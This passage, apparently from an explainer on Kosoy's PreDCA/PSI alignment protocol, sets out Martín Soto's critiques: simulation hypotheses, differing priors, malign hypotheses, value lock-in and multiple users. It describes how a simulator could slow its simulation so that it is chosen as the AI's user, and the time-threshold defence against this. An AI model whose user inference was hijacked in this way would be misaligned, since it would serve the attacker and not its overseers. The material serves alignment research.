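In PSI, the user is in Bob's position and the AI is in Alice's, because attackers would want to control the AI's decisions. If the AI came to believe a simulation hypothesis, the user would too, given the same evidence, and would want the AI to act on it. The conjecture does not imply that either will reject such hypotheses.

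The simulators might need only a crude copy of the user, such as one that reproduces everything the user types and does on camera but omits most of the user's private thoughts. The AI might then believe in a world in which the user would never expect to find themself. Kosoy replies that it is unclear whether a crude copy would work, because it would have to be good enough for the AI not to notice any difference from reality. If it did work, the designers could make the agent detector accept crude copies as users. Without that change, the detector might not recognize the copy as an agent at all, which could leave the simulator as the only candidate for the user.

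The user's prior may also differ from the AI's, as two Solomonoff priors do when they use different programming languages. If translating from either language to the other adds at most 10 bits to any hypothesis, the odds the two priors assign between a pair of hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Twenty observations, each twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under the false one, are enough to offset this. The difference therefore matters mainly where there are traps, because an AI that faces an irreversible decision after only five observations may make a choice the user would have rejected. Kosoy hopes the effect is not critical, and suggests that PSI could make more use of the user's inferred prior if necessary.

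The conjecture also applies only to pairs of physicalist agents. If people are Cartesian agents, it does not apply to the user and the AI, and Kosoy's argument for epistemic alignment does not work as it stands.

### Too many hypotheses to check

Martín Soto worried most that an AI using PreDCA would still have to search a huge space of hypotheses and weed out the malign ones. The space has to be huge for the AI to find the truth, and the AI's actions depend on what it finds there. Soto suspected that the space might be as large as the set of all possible programs for the AI. Finding safe hypotheses could then be as hard as the original problem of finding a safe AI.

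He and Kosoy discussed one type of attack in detail. Someone who runs a simulation can slow it down and respond to the AI almost instantly in simulated time. A protocol that picked the agent with the fastest connection would then choose the simulator as the user. Kosoy's time threshold for users prevents this. If the threshold is one second, and the human takes 0.4 seconds to affect the AI while the simulator takes 0.01 seconds, both count as users and the AI discards the hypothesis.

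Soto asked whether the simulator could also push the human over the threshold by subtly altering the simulated physics. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to match what the AI sees, including how the human responds to the AI. A tiny delay might go unnoticed, but it would leave the human well within the threshold. Soto accepted this. However, if the real world were a simulation of this kind, the rule would make the AI reject the true hypothesis.

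In response to the general worry, Kosoy said that she wants an algorithm with a known guarantee, such as a regret bound for a stated prior, and does not intend to prune hypotheses one type at a time. Researchers could get such an algorithm by modifying deep learning or by inventing something different. She argued that a large variety of attacks does not make a defence impossible, citing cryptography as an example.

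Soto agreed with this last point. But cryptographers have precise definitions of what an attacker can do, and PSI does not yet have comparable definitions for a learning algorithm, an agent and a user. The number of hypotheses does not prove that PSI must fail, but so far there is only an informal argument that it would handle them safely.

### Values fixed at one moment

If an AI built on PSI becomes powerful enough to shape the distant future, one person's values on one particular day could permanently affect it. Soto expected the inferred utility function to leave many decisions to future people, because most users would want that, but he thought it would still have lasting effects. The AI has to separate what people really value from the quirks of their civilisation, and he feared there are too many systematic biases for any theory to do this reliably.

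For example, suppose someone had built such an AI in 1800 for a user who accepted child labour as normal but also wanted moral questions to stay open to debate. If the AI inferred only the first attitude, it might have preserved child labour forever. People could still have abolished the practice if the AI also inferred the second attitude and gave it enough weight.

Kosoy does not consider lock-in a meaningful concern. If the user wants humanity to flourish and to keep revising its moral views, these wishes are part of the utility function, and the AI will protect them. She sees no loss in missing a future that is supposedly good regardless of what the user prefers. This answers the philosophical objection if one shares her view of ethics. It does not help if the AI's inference about the user is wrong, and a user who does not want moral views to change could still impose that preference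 on everyone else.

Despite his criticisms, Soto called PreDCA probably the most serious attempt to make something like coherent extrapolated volition workable. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

### More than one user

The 2023 version assumes a single user, and Kosoy jokingly leaves groups as an exercise for the reader. The rule against several users would have to change, because otherwise a team of five at the terminal would make the AI discard the true hypothesis. The protocol would also have to combine the users' utility functions. Nash bargaining is an obvious candidate, but its result depends on what each member would get without an agreement.

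A harder problem is that the AI would help people other than the user only to the extent that the user cares about them. Kosoy speculates that this may not need a separate solution, because the AI itself could arrange cooperation among all the agents who could affect the creation of this AI or similar ones. She calls such cooperation superrational, meaning that each party cooperates because it expects others who reason the same way to do so too. These agents would be something like the precursors in PreDCA, but as parties to a bargain rather than candidates for the user. The bargain would still leave out people with no influence over whether such an AI is built, such as young children, unless the parties cared about them.

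### Kosoy's view of PSI and later developments

Kosoy describes PSI as informal and fairly speculative, and considers the case for a mathematical theory of agents much stronger than the case for this protocol. As far as she can tell, however, PSI is the only protocol with an account of how to achieve robust inner alignment. She also counts it as an advantage that PSI limits the AI's abilities very little. A quantilizer may choose only among actions its base distribution makes reasonably likely, and a debater has to convince a human judge, whereas a PSI agent pursues the user's goals directly, with no restriction on its knowledge, its methods or the size of its effects. For the same reason, it has no other safeguard if it infers the wrong goals. Kosoy also concedes that the unusual objective and the work of adapting the prior to traps and side effects may make PSI less efficient than an unaligned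 AI.

Kosoy plans to develop the theory of agents first. PSI would then progress from an informal model to a rigorous one with unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power. Researchers would gradually limit the computing power and make the other assumptions more realistic, aiming for a model that people could conceivably build in some utopian scenario, for instance if all other AI development stopped for a hundred years. They would then work towards a practical system. Kosoy found it hard to say whether a solution would come in time.

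In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called the proposed fix for monotonicity potentially very important for PSI. Physicalist agents still lack a learning theory. In notes on the problem, Kosoy suggests that such an agent should learn mathematics instead of physics. Traps can prevent it from testing hypotheses about the physical world, but with enough computing power it can learn the outputs of programs, as long as running them has no side effects. It could then come close to the best plan under its prior about the physical world.

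Current work is mostly on the foundations. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, asks for money to hire a third researcher for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which consists of her and Alex Appel. She calls PSI "one candidate approach" to a provable alignment protocol. It is not among the group's three main areas of research:

- how learning algorithms can exploit the fact that the world is made of simpler parts;
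- metacognitive agents;
- situations with several agents.

The second area bears directly on PSI because the AI's advantage over the user is supposed to come from extra computing power. Kosoy also expects this area to explain how agents can deal with traps. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The funding site Manifund lists the request as not funded, with no money raised.
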